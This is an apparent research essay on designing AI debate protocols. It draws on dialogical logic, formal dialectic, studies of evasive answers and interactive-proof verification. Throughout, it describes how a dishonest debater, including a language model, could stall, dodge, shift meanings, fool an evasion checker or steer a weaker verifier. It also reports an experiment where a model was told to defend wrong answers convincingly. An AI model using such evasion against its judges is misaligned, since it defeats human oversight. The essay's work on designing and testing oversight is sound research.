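Walter Felscher's 1985 rule lets the Proponent repeat attacks but allows the Opponent to react only to the Proponent's most recent move. In the game about "if p then p", once the Proponent has answered with p, the Opponent can't return to the thesis and has nothing else to attack, so she loses at once. A looser version lets her return to earlier moves but attack each of the Proponent's statements only once. Both versions stop her from stalling, and the Proponent can win with the same theses under either.

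The Proponent can still stall. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game about the thesis "if not everything lacks a property, then something has it", played under the looser restriction on the Opponent. After the fifth move, the Proponent can only repeat an earlier attack, and the same four moves then recur endlessly. He gains nothing from this, because he can win only if the game is finite.

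This protects the verdict but doesn't keep disputes short. Clerbout points out that the dispute over "if p and q, then r" can still go on forever, and that in Felscher's classical games the Proponent can defend a contradiction forever by naming one example after another. A judge in an AI debate would have to read such an exchange until the round limit.

Felscher's rule would cause a further problem in a debate, because the Opponent could not go back to an earlier claim. A perfect player never needs to, since she can find the best attack immediately, but a real debater often sees the weakness in a claim only after hearing two more answers. The rule would also forbid her from returning to a question that the other side had dodged.

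### Counting attacks and answers

Clerbout limits both players in the same way. After the Proponent states the thesis, the Opponent and then the Proponent each choose a positive whole number, called a repetition rank. A player's rank is the maximum number of times that player may attack or defend against the same move. A player with rank 2 may attack any one statement up to twice and answer any one attack up to twice.

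If the Opponent chooses rank 3 in the game about "if p then p", she attacks the thesis three times, the Proponent answers each attack, and she loses. He needs only rank 1, because each attack is a separate move that he answers once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that choosing a large rank seldom helps because a player who can answer a challenge once can also answer it when the other player repeats it.

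Lorenz had used ranks earlier, but fixed them in the rules, with one rank for attacks and another for defences. In Clerbout's version the players choose, and one rank covers both. The remedies compare as follows:

| Remedy | What it limits | Can a game go on forever? | Main drawback for a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on exact repetition | Making the same move twice in response to the same earlier move | Only with "every" or "some" | Rewording gets round it |
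| Felscher's rule | The Opponent may react only to the latest move | Yes, but the Proponent doesn't win it | The Opponent can't return to a dodged question |
| Repetition ranks | The number of attacks on a statement and of answers to an attack | No | Useful questions count against the limit too |

Ranks make every game finite but not necessarily short, because a player may choose rank 1,000. A guarantee that the game will end is no help by itself to someone who has to pay for a judge's time. Clerbout's theorem shows how low the ranks can be.

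### A limit of one and two

The theorem covers classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, and formulas built with "and", "or", "if" and "not". The Proponent has a winning strategy for such a formula in the full game, where the players may choose any ranks, if and only if he has one when the Opponent's rank is 1 and his own is 2. In the full game he has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is valid, so the same is true of the game with these fixed ranks.

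The two players need different ranks because the rule about simple statements applies only to the Proponent. The Opponent may say anything the table of attacks and defences allows. If one of her options wins, she can take it immediately, so she never needs a second try. The Proponent can make only those simple statements she has already made, and may have to try one option to get the statement he needs for the other. Two tries are always enough for him, because "and", "or" and "if" each join only two parts.

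One try is not always enough, for example when the thesis is "p or not p", which is valid in classical logic, and both players have rank 1.

1. The Proponent states "p or not p".
2. The Opponent asks which.
3. He may not state p, because she hasn't, so he says "not p".
4. She attacks that by stating p.
5. An attack on "not p" has no answer, and p contains nothing to attack. He has also used up his one answer to her question in step 2, so he has no move and loses.

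With rank 2, the game is the same until step 5, when he answers the question from step 2 again, this time with p, which she stated in step 4. She has already used her one attack on the thesis, so she has no move left and he wins. The limit of one answer therefore gives the wrong verdict on a thesis he can always defend with two.

The same thing happens when a player needs two questions. Suppose the thesis is "not (p and not p)". The Opponent has to attack it by stating "p and not p". With rank 1, the Proponent can ask for only one half. If he asks for p, he gets it and can do nothing with it. If he asks for "not p", he can attack it only by stating p, which he can't do because she hasn't stated p separately. With rank 2, he asks for both halves, uses p to attack "not p", and wins.

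This second example matters more for debate design, because liars are often caught contradicting themselves. Suppose a debater says that a valve was open all night and that no water passed through it, and the opponent may ask only one question about that statement. The opponent can pin down what "open" means or what "no water" means, but would need both to show that the two claims conflict. A limit of one question per statement would therefore protect self-contradictory statements, which most need questioning.

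Under the classical rule, the Proponent wins the game about "p or not p" by giving a second answer after hearing his opponent's reply. *Dialogical Insights on Structural Rules* (Rahman, 2022) describes this as the difference between classical and constructive logic, since only a classical defender of an "or" may change his choice. Under the intuitionistic rule, the Proponent loses with "p or not p" whatever rank he chooses, because he can never answer the attack on "not p" and so can never return to the earlier question.

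Neither logic is wrong, but a debate about facts resembles the stricter game. In Irving and colleagues' digit experiment, for instance, the judge was right far more often when the liar had to name its digit in advance. A protocol can limit questions and answers separately, as Lorenz did, and let debaters ask several questions about a claim but answer each question only once. It must then allow a debater who honestly thinks that one of two things is true, but does not know which, to say so without picking one.

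### Why no fixed limit always works

The theorem does not hold for formulas that contain "every" and "some". The Opponent still needs only rank 1, but Clerbout shows that no single rank is enough for the Proponent in every case.

Clerbout's example is a chain, which is easier to follow as a story about ancestors. The Opponent grants that an ancestor of someone's ancestor is also that person's ancestor, and that anyone who carries a certain gene passes it to every descendant. She also grants that Ann is an ancestor of Ben, Ben of Cal, Cal of Dee and Dee of Eve, and that Ann carries the gene. The Proponent has to get her to admit that Eve carries it. He first has to apply her claim about ancestors three times, getting her to admit that Ann is an ancestor of Cal, then of Dee, then of Eve. A longer chain takes more applications.

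Rank 2 is enough for the Proponent in this chain, although Clerbout concludes that he needs rank 3. The Proponent can ask the Opponent twice what her claim about ancestors implies for Ann. She gives the same answer both times, but the rules count the two answers as separate moves. He may question each one twice, which gives him four questions where he needs three.

The general result still holds. The claim about ancestors mentions three people, and with rank 2 he can make at most two choices for each, so he can apply it at most eight times. A long enough chain needs more applications than that, and for any other fixed rank there is also a chain that needs more than the rank allows. Clerbout connects this to the fact that no program can decide, for every formula with "every" and "some", whether it is valid.

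The chain shows that a limit on questions has to grow with the length of the argument, much as the number of rounds does. It also shows that a per-statement limit is easy to evade if a repeated answer counts as a new statement, because a debater can then get more questions by asking for the same answer again.

### How far the games resemble a debate

In these games, a player can't be evasive in the way a debater can, because the table lists every legal attack and answer, and "what do you mean by p?" is not one of them. A player may postpone an answer by attacking something else, but a rank limits these attacks, so the player must eventually answer or lose. By contrast, a debate with a round limit can end while a question is still open, and the debater who failed to answer it may face no penalty.

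The games also don't require anyone to judge whether two statements are the same, because the letter p always stands for the same statement. In the 2019 debates, by contrast, "the iceberg" sometimes meant the ice alone and sometimes the ice with its air. A rule against repetition in ordinary language needs a person or model to decide what counts as a repetition, and that decision can be wrong.

These games also have no judge who could be fooled. A player who runs out of moves loses, however persuasive they sound. Judges in the 2019 debates couldn't keep track of which objections the debaters had answered, so an honest debater might well have repeated a point to help them.

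Finally, the games test whether a thesis holds because of its logical form, which isn't what most debates are about. The Proponent can't win with "not p" for any simple statement p, because the Opponent states p and the Proponent has no reply. Whether the water level falls when an iceberg with a spike in it melts depends on physics, so logical moves alone can't settle it. Clerbout's theorem therefore doesn't prove that two questions are enough in a debate, though the reasoning behind the number still applies. A debater who builds a case on the other side's admissions needs about as many questions as the claim has parts, while a debater who already knows which part is false needs only one.

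Paul Bricman's "bounded defensibility" (2023) was an early attempt to apply this tradition to language models. Roughly, it treats a claim as well supported if a debater with limited resources can defend it against challengers. A winning strategy guarantees that a claim survives every possible attack, but a language model's successful defense shows only that the claim survived the attacks its challengers made.

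### When a debater needs to repeat something

A second family of dialogue games is closer to ordinary argument. Charles Hamblin started it with his book *Fallacies* (1970), in which each player has a public list of commitments. Jim Mackenzie's game DC (1979) adds a rule against repetition that bars players from stating anything to which both are already committed. This stops them from spending turns on agreed points but leaves them free to restate what the other side disputes.

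In an AI debate, the freedom to repeat claims the other side hasn't accepted is a weakness, because those are the claims debaters tend to repeat. A stricter rule would forbid a debater from restating its earlier claims, whether or not the other side accepts them. The usual objection is that people sometimes need to repeat themselves, to remind a listener of a forgotten point or to bring the discussion back to the topic.

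There are two stronger reasons to repeat something in a debate. The other side may have admitted something that makes an old question worth asking again, as in the game about "not not (p or not p)". Or the other side may not have answered the question. In the iceberg exchange, the honest debater asked whether uneven density would change the water level and got two questions in reply. A flat ban on repetition would have let this dodge work by preventing the honest debater from asking again.

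A debater can remind a forgetful judge of an earlier point by citing the turn number instead of repeating the point. The citation takes a few words rather than a whole turn, and the judge can look up what the debater originally said.

### A repetition rule for debates

A protocol could combine these points in the following rule.

1. *Questions match parts.* When a debater makes a claim, the opponent may ask one question about each part of it that could be false on its own. A claim about three baths allows three questions.
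2. *One free repeat for a dodge.* If a reply doesn't settle the question, the opponent may ask it once more without using up the allowance.
3. *Other repeats need a reason.* A debater may otherwise repeat a question only by quoting something that the other side has said since and that bears on it.
4. *A repeated answer is not a new claim.* It shares the allowance of the original, so asking for the same answer twice earns no extra questions.
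5. *Point back instead of restating.* A debater refers to its own earlier arguments by turn number. The protocol removes restatements from the transcript before the judge reads it, and the debater doesn't get the turn back.

The rule matching the number of questions to the number of parts comes from Clerbout's proof, where the limit of two reflects the two parts of an "and" or an "or". The ban on repeating a question without a reason comes from the exception in the older intuitionistic games. The treatment of repeated answers closes the gap in the ancestor example. The free repeat has no counterpart in dialogical logic, where a dodge isn't a legal move, and it requires a definition of what counts as an answer.

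In the iceberg exchange, the rule would have let the honest debater immediately ask about uneven density again. If the dishonest debater had replied with a second counter-question, a judge could have seen, without understanding the physics, that the point was still unanswered after two attempts. The rule would also have stopped the dishonest debater from filling the remaining turns with new versions of the density claim, as long as whoever enforced the rule recognised them as the same claim.

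The weakest part of the rule is recognizing repeats. A person or a model has to compare each new statement with the earlier ones. If the checker misses a reworded repeat, the staller gains a turn. If it mistakes a new argument for an old one, which can easily happen when the argument sharpens an earlier point, it deletes something that an honest debater needed to say. It is probably better to let doubtful statements through and rely on the limits on questions and rounds to contain the damage. The checker should not be one of the debaters, who would gain by calling the other side's best argument a repeat.

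A dishonest debater might also exploit the first part of the rule by making claims with many parts, all of which the opponent has to consider. Limiting the length of a turn helps, and so does counting only the parts that the verdict depends on. An honest debater who knows which part is false can ignore the rest, but one who doesn't may run out of rounds before finding it, even though the rule allows enough questions.

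The repetition rule can't replace the round limit, because the number of permitted questions multiplies with each level of answers. If every claim has three parts and every answer is itself a claim with three parts, the opponent may ask 3 questions about the opening claim, 9 about the answers, and 27 about the next set of answers. That is 39 questions at a depth of three, not counting free repeats. A debate that follows a single line of argument to the same depth needs only three. The round limit makes the questioner choose which line to follow, while the repetition rule keeps a debater from wasting those three rounds on the same move.

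## Ruling on evasive answers and non-answers

The free repeat for a dodged question works only if somebody can tell that a reply has left the question unsettled. This is easy in the games about formulas, because a table lists every legal answer. Formal dialectic extends the idea to arguments about anything. Krabbe (1982), in *Studies in Dialogical Logic*, describes a system of formal dialectics as any rigorous set of rules for resolving a conflict of avowed opinions by verbal means, and says the parties should ideally agree on the rules before they argue. Several of these systems contain short lists of permitted replies that a debate protocol can borrow.

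### Commitment stores and permitted replies

Hamblin called each player's public list of commitments a commitment store. A player adds to the list by stating something and deletes from it by withdrawing something. *Arresting Circles in Formal Dialogues* (Woods and Walton, 1978) contrasts this finite store with one that contains everything that follows from a player's beliefs, which would be infinite as soon as it contained anything. A player is therefore not automatically committed to the consequences of its statements, and the opponent has to draw them out by asking.

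A question in Hamblin's game offers a list of alternatives, such as whether a melting iceberg raises the water level a little or a lot. The player who is asked may choose one, deny both, refuse to commit to "a little or a lot", or refuse to choose between them. The question adds "a little or a lot" to that player's commitment store unless the player denies it or refuses to commit to it. A player who only refuses to choose is therefore on record as accepting that the level rises, just as a loaded question traps people in ordinary conversation.

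Mackenzie's *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979) builds on Hamblin's work and presents a game, DC, that has only yes-or-no questions. After "Is it the case that P?", the next move must be "P", "not P", or "no commitment P". A player may also challenge a statement by asking "Why P?". The other player must then withdraw P, give a reason for it, or show that it follows from what the challenger has already accepted. In *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, Moore and Hobbs proposed DC as a model for conversations between people and computers.

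In DC, the honest debater in the 2019 iceberg exchange would have asked, "Is it the case that the water level changes if the ice has frozen unevenly?" The dishonest debater could not have replied with a question, and since "yes" and "no" were both damaging, the best reply would have been "no commitment".

DC does not always let a debater stop at that reply. Suppose the dishonest debater has already said that differences in density change the level, and that unevenly frozen ice differs in density from place to place. Together these statements imply that the level changes. The honest debater can demand a resolution, and the dishonest debater must then either accept the conclusion or withdraw one of the two statements.

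Hamblin's game has no such penalty for withdrawing a particular statement, so a player can keep withdrawing whatever the opponent is about to use. An accurate record of the withdrawals doesn't solve this, because the opponent needs the earlier statements to stay in place long enough to build a case on them.

### Looser and stricter games

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) describes two kinds of persuasion dialogue, permissive and rigorous. In the permissive kind, a turn can hold several moves, and players can take back much of what they have conceded. A player asked to concede something must either concede it or decline. If the refusal looks insincere, the questioner can ask whether the player is serious, and a player who has been relying on the statement should then admit it. In the rigorous kind, players cannot retract concessions, and each has to deal directly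 with what the other has just said.

Walton and Krabbe also let players enter a rigorous dialogue in the middle of a permissive one to settle a narrow point. A debate protocol could do the same, with free text for the opening arguments and strict questioning once the debaters have found the claim they disagree about. The "are you serious?" question is harder to copy, because nobody can see which unstated assumptions a debater has been relying on.

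Henry Prakken's *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (2005) requires every move after the first to reply to an earlier move by the other side, either attacking it or surrendering to it. A player attacks a claim by asking "why?" and surrenders to it by conceding. The claimant attacks the "why?" by giving an argument and surrenders by retracting the claim. A claim stands only if every attack on it has been successfully attacked in turn. If a debater asks "why?" and never gets an argument, the claim falls, whatever else the claimant has written since, and the judge doesn't need to work out why no argument came.

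With a round limit, this rule would let a questioner defeat any claim by asking "why?" in the last turn. A protocol that uses the rule has to bar new questions in that turn or guarantee a reply to each one.

| System | Vague answer | Counter-question | Loaded question | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin | Not a legal reply | Not a legal reply | The player may deny or disown the assumption | Allowed at any time |
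| Mackenzie's DC | Not a legal reply | Not a legal reply to a question | "No" or "no commitment", but neither names the false assumption | Allowed, but the opponent may attack whatever still implies the statement |
| Walton and Krabbe, permissive | The player must concede or decline | Allowed in the same turn as a reply | The player may decline | Mostly allowed |
| Walton and Krabbe, rigorous | Not a legal reply | Only as an attack on something the questioner has said | Hard to ask, because questions target what a player has said | Forbidden |
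| Prakken | The challenge stands | The challenge stands, unless the reply attacks a claim in the other side's argument | "Why P?" is legal only if the other side has claimed P | Counts as surrendering the statement |

All five systems assume that anyone can see which reply a player has given. But a language model writes a paragraph, and somebody has to decide whether it counts as a "yes". According to *The Interpretation of Questions in Dialogue*, speakers accept a question by answering it or saying they don't know the answer, and reject it by saying "I won't answer". They can also accept or reject a question by implication.

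A protocol can reduce the guesswork by making the debater open each reply with a fixed phrase: "yes", "no", "I don't know", or "the question wrongly assumes that", followed by the assumption. The debater may add a short explanation, and the checker then only has to decide whether it contradicts the opening phrase or makes it meaningless. Questions that ask for a quantity need a number or a range instead. These rules catch refusals and counter-questions almost automatically, but they do little about a debater who says "yes" and then redefines the words in the question.

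### How often people notice a dodge

Judges are likely to miss many dodges if they have to spot them unaided. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) showed people a four-minute mock political debate in which one speaker gave the same answer about universal health care whatever the question. Some viewers heard the moderator ask about health care, and others heard a question about illegal drug use. Viewers then picked the topic of the question from a list of four, so guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

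In the first experiment, 85% of viewers remembered the question when the speaker had answered it, and 45% remembered it when he had dodged. Results after the dodge depended heavily on what the viewers were attending to:

| Condition | Viewers who remembered the drug question |
|---|---|
| Experiment 1: told to think about whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Experiment 1: no particular instruction | 39% |
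| Experiment 1: told to watch whether the speakers answered | 69% |
| Experiment 4: question not on screen during the answer | 39% |
| Experiment 4: question on screen during the answer | 88% |

Displaying the question helped viewers more than warning them to watch for dodges, although the two results come from different experiments. Nearly a third of the viewers who were warned still could not say what the speaker had been asked.

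A dodge worked best when it stayed close to the topic. When the moderator asked about the War on Terror and got the health care answer, 70% of viewers remembered the question, and viewers rated the speaker 2.75 out of 6 for qualities such as honesty and likeability. When the question was about drugs, the dodge earned 3.28, about the same as a real answer (3.46). In another experiment, a speaker who answered the right question with pauses and "um"s scored 2.78, while one who fluently answered the wrong question scored 3.24. An unaided judge may therefore favor a smooth evader over an honest debater who hesitates.

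Debate judges have more reason to pay attention than these viewers, who were watching casually. But judges have to follow many questions about an unfamiliar subject. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues' judges also lost track of objections, even though they were motivated.

How the question is worded on screen probably matters. Rogers and Norton suspect that a vague summary such as "the economy" could help someone dodge the question, because an answer to a related question still fits it. In the iceberg exchange, for example, the dishonest debater's reply looks relevant under the label "density" but plainly doesn't answer the full question, which was whether the level would stay the same.

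### How well models spot evasion

Most recent tests of automatic detection of evasive answers use political interviews and company earnings calls. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems sorted US presidents' answers into clear replies, clear non-replies and ambivalent replies, which look like answers but allow more than one reading. Entrants could also sort the answers into nine narrower types, such as dodging, deflecting, answering in part and claiming ignorance.

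*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) includes a typical deflection in its Romanian data. An interviewer asked a president whether forests were a matter of national security. The president replied that they were a matter of national spirit and expressed confidence that things would improve.

Contests like this usually report macro-F1. Each class gets an F1 score that combines precision (the share of answers the system put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of the class's answers that the system found). Macro-F1 averages these scores with equal weight, so a system can't score well by ignoring a rare class.

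| Work | Answers tested | Labels | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | 237 from US presidents | 3 | 0.89 macro-F1 |
| Thomas and colleagues | 237 from US presidents | 9 | 0.68 macro-F1 |
| Ștefan and Nisioi | 296 from Romanian presidents | 3 | 0.76 macro-F1 |
| Ștefan and Nisioi | 296 from Romanian presidents | 9 | 0.68 macro-F1 |

The three-label scores have risen quickly. According to Thomas and colleagues, the best system from 2024 scored 0.68, and ChatGPT without examples scored 0.41. *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering* (2026) reports a baseline of 56% accuracy for GPT-3.5. It also describes a sensible procedure in which a checker identifies what the question requested, decides whether the answer provides it fully, partly or not at all, and only then chooses a label. The contest's winner first sorted answers into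 the nine types, then derived the three broad labels from them.

The contest scoring was lenient, since a system got credit for matching any one of the human labellers. Human labellers disagreed on some distinctions. Thomas and colleagues measure agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Their labellers' agreement was 0.97 when separating clear replies from clear non-replies, but only 0.65 to 0.71 when one of the two was ambivalent. In the Romanian data, labellers matched an expert on 94% to 95% of the broad labels and 85% to 89% of the narrow ones, and agreement among them was lowest for deflection, at 0.36. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that most of its system's errors also came from confusing ambivalent replies with clear ones. An evasive debater would naturally give replies that are hard to place between the two.

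A checker can also wrongly flag a direct answer as evasive. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026), in *EvasionBench*, trained a small model to classify executives' answers to analysts as direct, intermediate or fully evasive. It labelled 84.8% of 1,000 test answers correctly and did best on full evasion. Of its 152 errors, 52% were direct answers labelled intermediate. The test set had equal numbers of each kind, so the model misjudged roughly a quarter of the direct answers, usually because of hedged wording. For example, an executive who was asked whether something was still expected to occur replied that they did expect it to occur soon, and the model labelled this intermediate.

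This error would mainly affect honest debaters who state their uncertainty, since a liar can always sound certain. The label also depends on the checker. Ma and colleagues had three models settle the label for 3,645 answers on which two earlier labels disagreed. Claude Opus 4.5 chose "direct" for 53% of the answers, while GPT-5.2 chose "intermediate" for 57%.

Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but borderline answers will remain a problem because people disagree about how to label them. A trained debater might also try to fool the classifier, which none of the politicians or executives was doing. Thomas and colleagues warn against treating a system's labels as stand-alone evidence about a speaker, which is a reason to let debaters contest a ruling.

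### What a dodge should cost

The mildest option is to display open questions, word for word, next to the transcript. This takes almost no effort, and no debater loses a point through a checker's mistake. Evidence from Rogers and Norton directly supports it, at least for helping people remember what the question was. But a questioner can fill the list with trivial questions to make the other side look evasive. A cap of two or three open questions per debater prevents this by making a questioner at the cap drop one before adding another. Neither debater should decide when a question is closed, because each would decide in their own favor.

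The list leaves the judge to decide how much an unanswered question should count. A judge who doesn't understand the subject may give it no weight, so the protocol may need a penalty for not answering.

Before any penalty, the questioner should use the free repeat to rephrase the question, in case it was unclear. The rephrased question can name the missing part: "You explained how density affects floating. Does the level change, yes or no?" Rephrasing uses up a turn, which helps a debater who is stalling. It also tempts the questioner to substitute a harder question, so the new wording may narrow the original but shouldn't add anything to it.

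If the debater doesn't answer the rephrased question either, the protocol can treat the disputed claim as withdrawn, so the debater can no longer rely on it or on anything that depends on it. This follows Prakken's treatment of an unanswered "why?", and it is roughly proportionate, since the loss depends on how much the claim mattered. The withdrawal should not count as admitting the opposite, so a debater who cannot justify the claim that a valve was open has not admitted that it was closed.

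Losing a claim doesn't deter a debater who makes many claims that take little effort and lets the questioner win the unimportant ones. A protocol can reduce this problem by making each debater list, at the start, the few claims its answer depends on and applying the penalty only to those. An honest debater may also lose a true claim because it cannot explain it, and this case needs a separate rule.

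Making a debater lose the whole debate for an evasive answer is the strongest deterrent, and it gives training a clear signal. This penalty suits protocols with a formal test for illegal replies, such as Li and colleagues' protocol, in which a debater loses for giving sub-claims that don't add up. In free-text debates, one wrong ruling would decide the outcome, and both sides would have reason to argue about the rules instead of the question. The penalty is probably best kept for outright refusals to choose any permitted reply, which labellers and models recognise most reliably.

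### Unfair questions

Any penalty for not answering also gives debaters a reason to ask questions that can't be answered. A dishonest debater could ask whether the iceberg with the air bubble makes the bath overflow at once or only after it melts. The bath never overflows, so both choices are false, but a checker may wrongly count a refusal to choose as evasion. A debater could also ask an unfair question by packing three issues into one sentence or requesting a figure that nobody has.

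The reply "the question wrongly assumes that the bath overflows" deals with the loaded question if it counts as a full answer. It also commits the debater to a definite claim that the questioner can attack, so a debater who uses it to evade a fair question has a new claim to defend.

Limiting each question to one issue keeps debaters from packing several into one sentence. Researchers who label evasive answers have needed the same rule. Ștefan and Nisioi removed 2,053 multi-part entries from their data, and Thomas and colleagues split multi-part questions before labelling the answers.

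The questioner should also have to quote the claim it is challenging, which rules out challenges to things that nobody said. If the checker finds a question unfair, it should still count against the questioner's allowance. The checker should rule on questions and answers without knowing which side is defending which verdict, as far as the transcript allows.

### Twelve questions

The number of dodges allowed without penalty strongly affects how much a debate settles. Suppose the honest debater has twelve questions and at least twelve issues to raise, and the dishonest debater dodges whenever it can without penalty.

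| Rule on dodges | Most questions spent on one issue | Fewest issues settled |
|---|---|---|
| No ruling | No limit | 0 |
| Two free dodges per issue, then an answer or loss of the point | 3 | 4 |
| The second dodge loses the point | 2 | 6 |
| The first dodge loses the point | 1 | 12 |

Under any of the last three rules, the guaranteed number of settled issues is twelve divided by one more than the number of dodges allowed without penalty. More issues are settled if a dishonest debater sometimes answers at once. Some issues may be settled by forfeit, in which case the judge learns who lost the point but little about the subject.

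The strictest rule is clearly best on this count, but this assumes that the checker never makes mistakes. *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that, on the 237 new answers, the first stage of the contest's third-placed system recognised 88% of clear replies, 75% of ambivalent ones and 83% of clear non-replies.

If an honest debater answers twelve questions clearly, this checker has about a 12% chance of wrongly flagging each answer.

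- *The first dodge loses the point.* The honest debater loses 1.4 points on average and has a 78% chance of losing at least one. If a dodge lost the whole debate, it would lose 78% of the time.
- *The second dodge loses the point.* The checker has to be wrong twice in a row on the same issue. The honest debater loses about 0.15 points on average and has a 13% chance of losing any.

These figures assume that the checker's errors are independent, which they probably aren't. If a careful hedge triggers the flag once, the same hedge will trigger it again, so a second chance helps much less. The flag should therefore come with an explanation of what was missing. A debater who learns that "we do expect it" failed because it lacked a definite answer can then say "yes, with about 80% confidence".

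The checker's errors also weaken the guarantee of twelve settled issues. If the dishonest debater gives twelve vague answers, the checker would mislabel about three of them and might accept those as clear. With a checker this inaccurate, allowing one dodge per issue seems better. The honest debater is then guaranteed only six settled issues, but it rarely loses a point it has earned. The stricter rule becomes reasonable with a fixed set of opening phrases and a much more accurate checker.

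### Accepting a claim only through passed checks

In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a user accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed, so the protocol needs no ruling on evasion. They model it on interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier who can test the prover. A language model is the prover and the user is the verifier.

The user keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. Before each round, the user decides whether it will be a check or a request for clarification. For a check, the user also needs an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would pass. If the claim passes, the user divides the evidence value by that limit, so a check that a false claim passes at most half the time doubles the value. The user accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim, so a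 δ of 5% requires a value of 20. The user rejects the claim if it fails one check. A clarification leaves the value unchanged but uses up a round.

Suppose the value starts at 1 and doubles with each check the model passes, so after three checks it is 8. The user asks for the next detail, and the model evades the question.

1. If it refuses, gives a vague answer or asks a question back, the user doesn't have the detail to check. The check fails and the user rejects the claim.
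2. It can't turn the round into a clarification by asking what the user meant, because the user settled the kind of round before seeing the reply.
3. If the user had chosen to ask for clarification, the value would stay at 8. With a limit of five rounds, only one would remain, which could raise the value to 16 at most. The claim would then fail for lack of rounds.

So a non-answer earns nothing directly. This holds even if the user can't tell whether the model is evading, confused or ignorant.

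Evasion can still indirectly help false claims pass, by making the user's checks less reliable. To allow for the user's mistakes, Zhang and colleagues put the limit on a false claim's chance of passing a check at 1 − c(1 − q), where q is its chance of passing a check carried out correctly and c is the lowest chance that the user carries out the check correctly. With q at 0.5 and c at 0.9, the limit is 0.55, and six passes are enough to reach the threshold of 20. But if confusing replies lower c to 0.6 without the user realising it, a false claim could pass each check up to 70% of the time and all six nearly 12% of the time, more than double the 5% the user had accepted.

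The guarantee therefore holds only if the estimate of c covers the most confusing replies a model could give. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this condition, but they haven't tested with people whether anyone can meet it.

A model can also use its answers to steer the user towards questions it can handle. The user can counter this by drawing a fixed share of checks at random from a complete list. If only half the checks are random and the others catch nothing, the chance that a check catches a false claim falls from, say, a half to a quarter. The user then needs eleven passes instead of five, assuming no mistakes in checking.

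Random checks take many rounds when an error could be in many places. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which involves 100 requirements. The user checks one at random in each round, with a 90% chance of doing it correctly. If only one requirement fails, the false claim passes each check about 99% of the time, so the user needs 332 passes to reach the threshold. With a budget of 20 rounds, the user has to reject every such schedule, including the correct ones.

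Questioning without prescribed checks does not guarantee that a verifier will reject wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to hard science questions while a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it and decided whether to accept. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers, and 9% when the researchers told Sonnet that the verifier was smaller and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, where Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones.

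To work in a debate, the protocol needs to count clarifications against the questioner's own allowance and guarantee the defender a set number of rounds in which to pass checks. Otherwise, the side attacking a claim could use up the rounds by asking for one clarification after another. The protocol rejects a claim when the rounds run out, which is safe for a user who can decline to rely on it. In a debate, though, the rejection may make the attacker win.

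## Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

A debater can answer every question clearly and still evade by changing what a word means from one answer to the next. A checker that looks at one answer at a time is unlikely to notice. Barnes and colleagues called this the ambiguity problem and addressed it by questioning a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. That copy has not seen the later exchanges, so it cannot choose a meaning to suit them.

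### A claim with two meanings

Suppose the dishonest debater wants to establish a false conclusion, Y. It argues that X is true and that X implies Y, where X has two reasonable meanings. Under the first, X is true but doesn't imply Y. Under the second, X implies Y but is false. If the honest debater attacks X, the dishonest one claims to have meant the first. If the honest debater attacks the step from X to Y, the dishonest one claims to have meant the second. This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack.

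The team met the problem in the iceberg debates, where one debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when its air escapes, so the bath overflows. "The displacement due to the iceberg" sounds precise, but it leaves at least four things open:

- whether "the iceberg" includes the air bubble;
- whether "displacement" means the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the ice's weight pushes aside;
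- whether "weight" allows for the slight lift that the surrounding air gives;
- whether displaced air counts as well as displaced water.

Whether a statement about the displacement is true can depend on any of these. Four two-way choices allow up to 16 readings, and nobody can rule out 15 of them in a couple of sentences.

If an ambiguous phrase had only two meanings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant, but when it has many, some ambiguity remains however much the judge has time to read. The honest debater can also point out that the opponent used the phrase differently a round ago, but this takes many words and is hard to follow, and Barnes and colleagues found that it didn't work reliably. The judge can't just penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters also say ambiguous things. Narrowing a debate makes the problem worse, since a claim loses its context when it moves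 into a new round.

Barnes first hoped to make debaters write down in advance every claim they would need, and then allow only moves that cited one of those claims. Barnes told Filan that this was unworkable because a debate can go in too many directions, and an adversary will look for a question the list doesn't cover.

### The rules of 2020

The rules that Barnes and colleagues published in 2020 replaced free text with short, numbered claims and a fixed order of play. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

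1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, consisting of two to four supporting claims. The position and its support may take up 250 characters in total.
2. Both then object, again at the same time, to any of the opponent's claims or to the structure of the opponent's argument. All of one debater's objections together may take up 250 characters.
3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
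4. If the depth limit allows, one challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the depth limit falls by one.
5. When the depth limit reaches zero, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the last round. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

Debaters move simultaneously because whoever set the framework in free-text debates had an advantage. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made only true claims within that framework, which left the honest debater attacking their argument instead of making its own. The rules don't specify who picks the objection in step 4. In their tests, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose, so that a good result would hold even in the worst case.

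At the end, the judge learns that both debaters are trying to be convincing and that exactly one is being as truthful and helpful as possible. The judge then decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with or without the objection. These instructions make judging easier because the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on, and can settle the debate on compelling evidence of one lie without weighing two whole arguments against each other.

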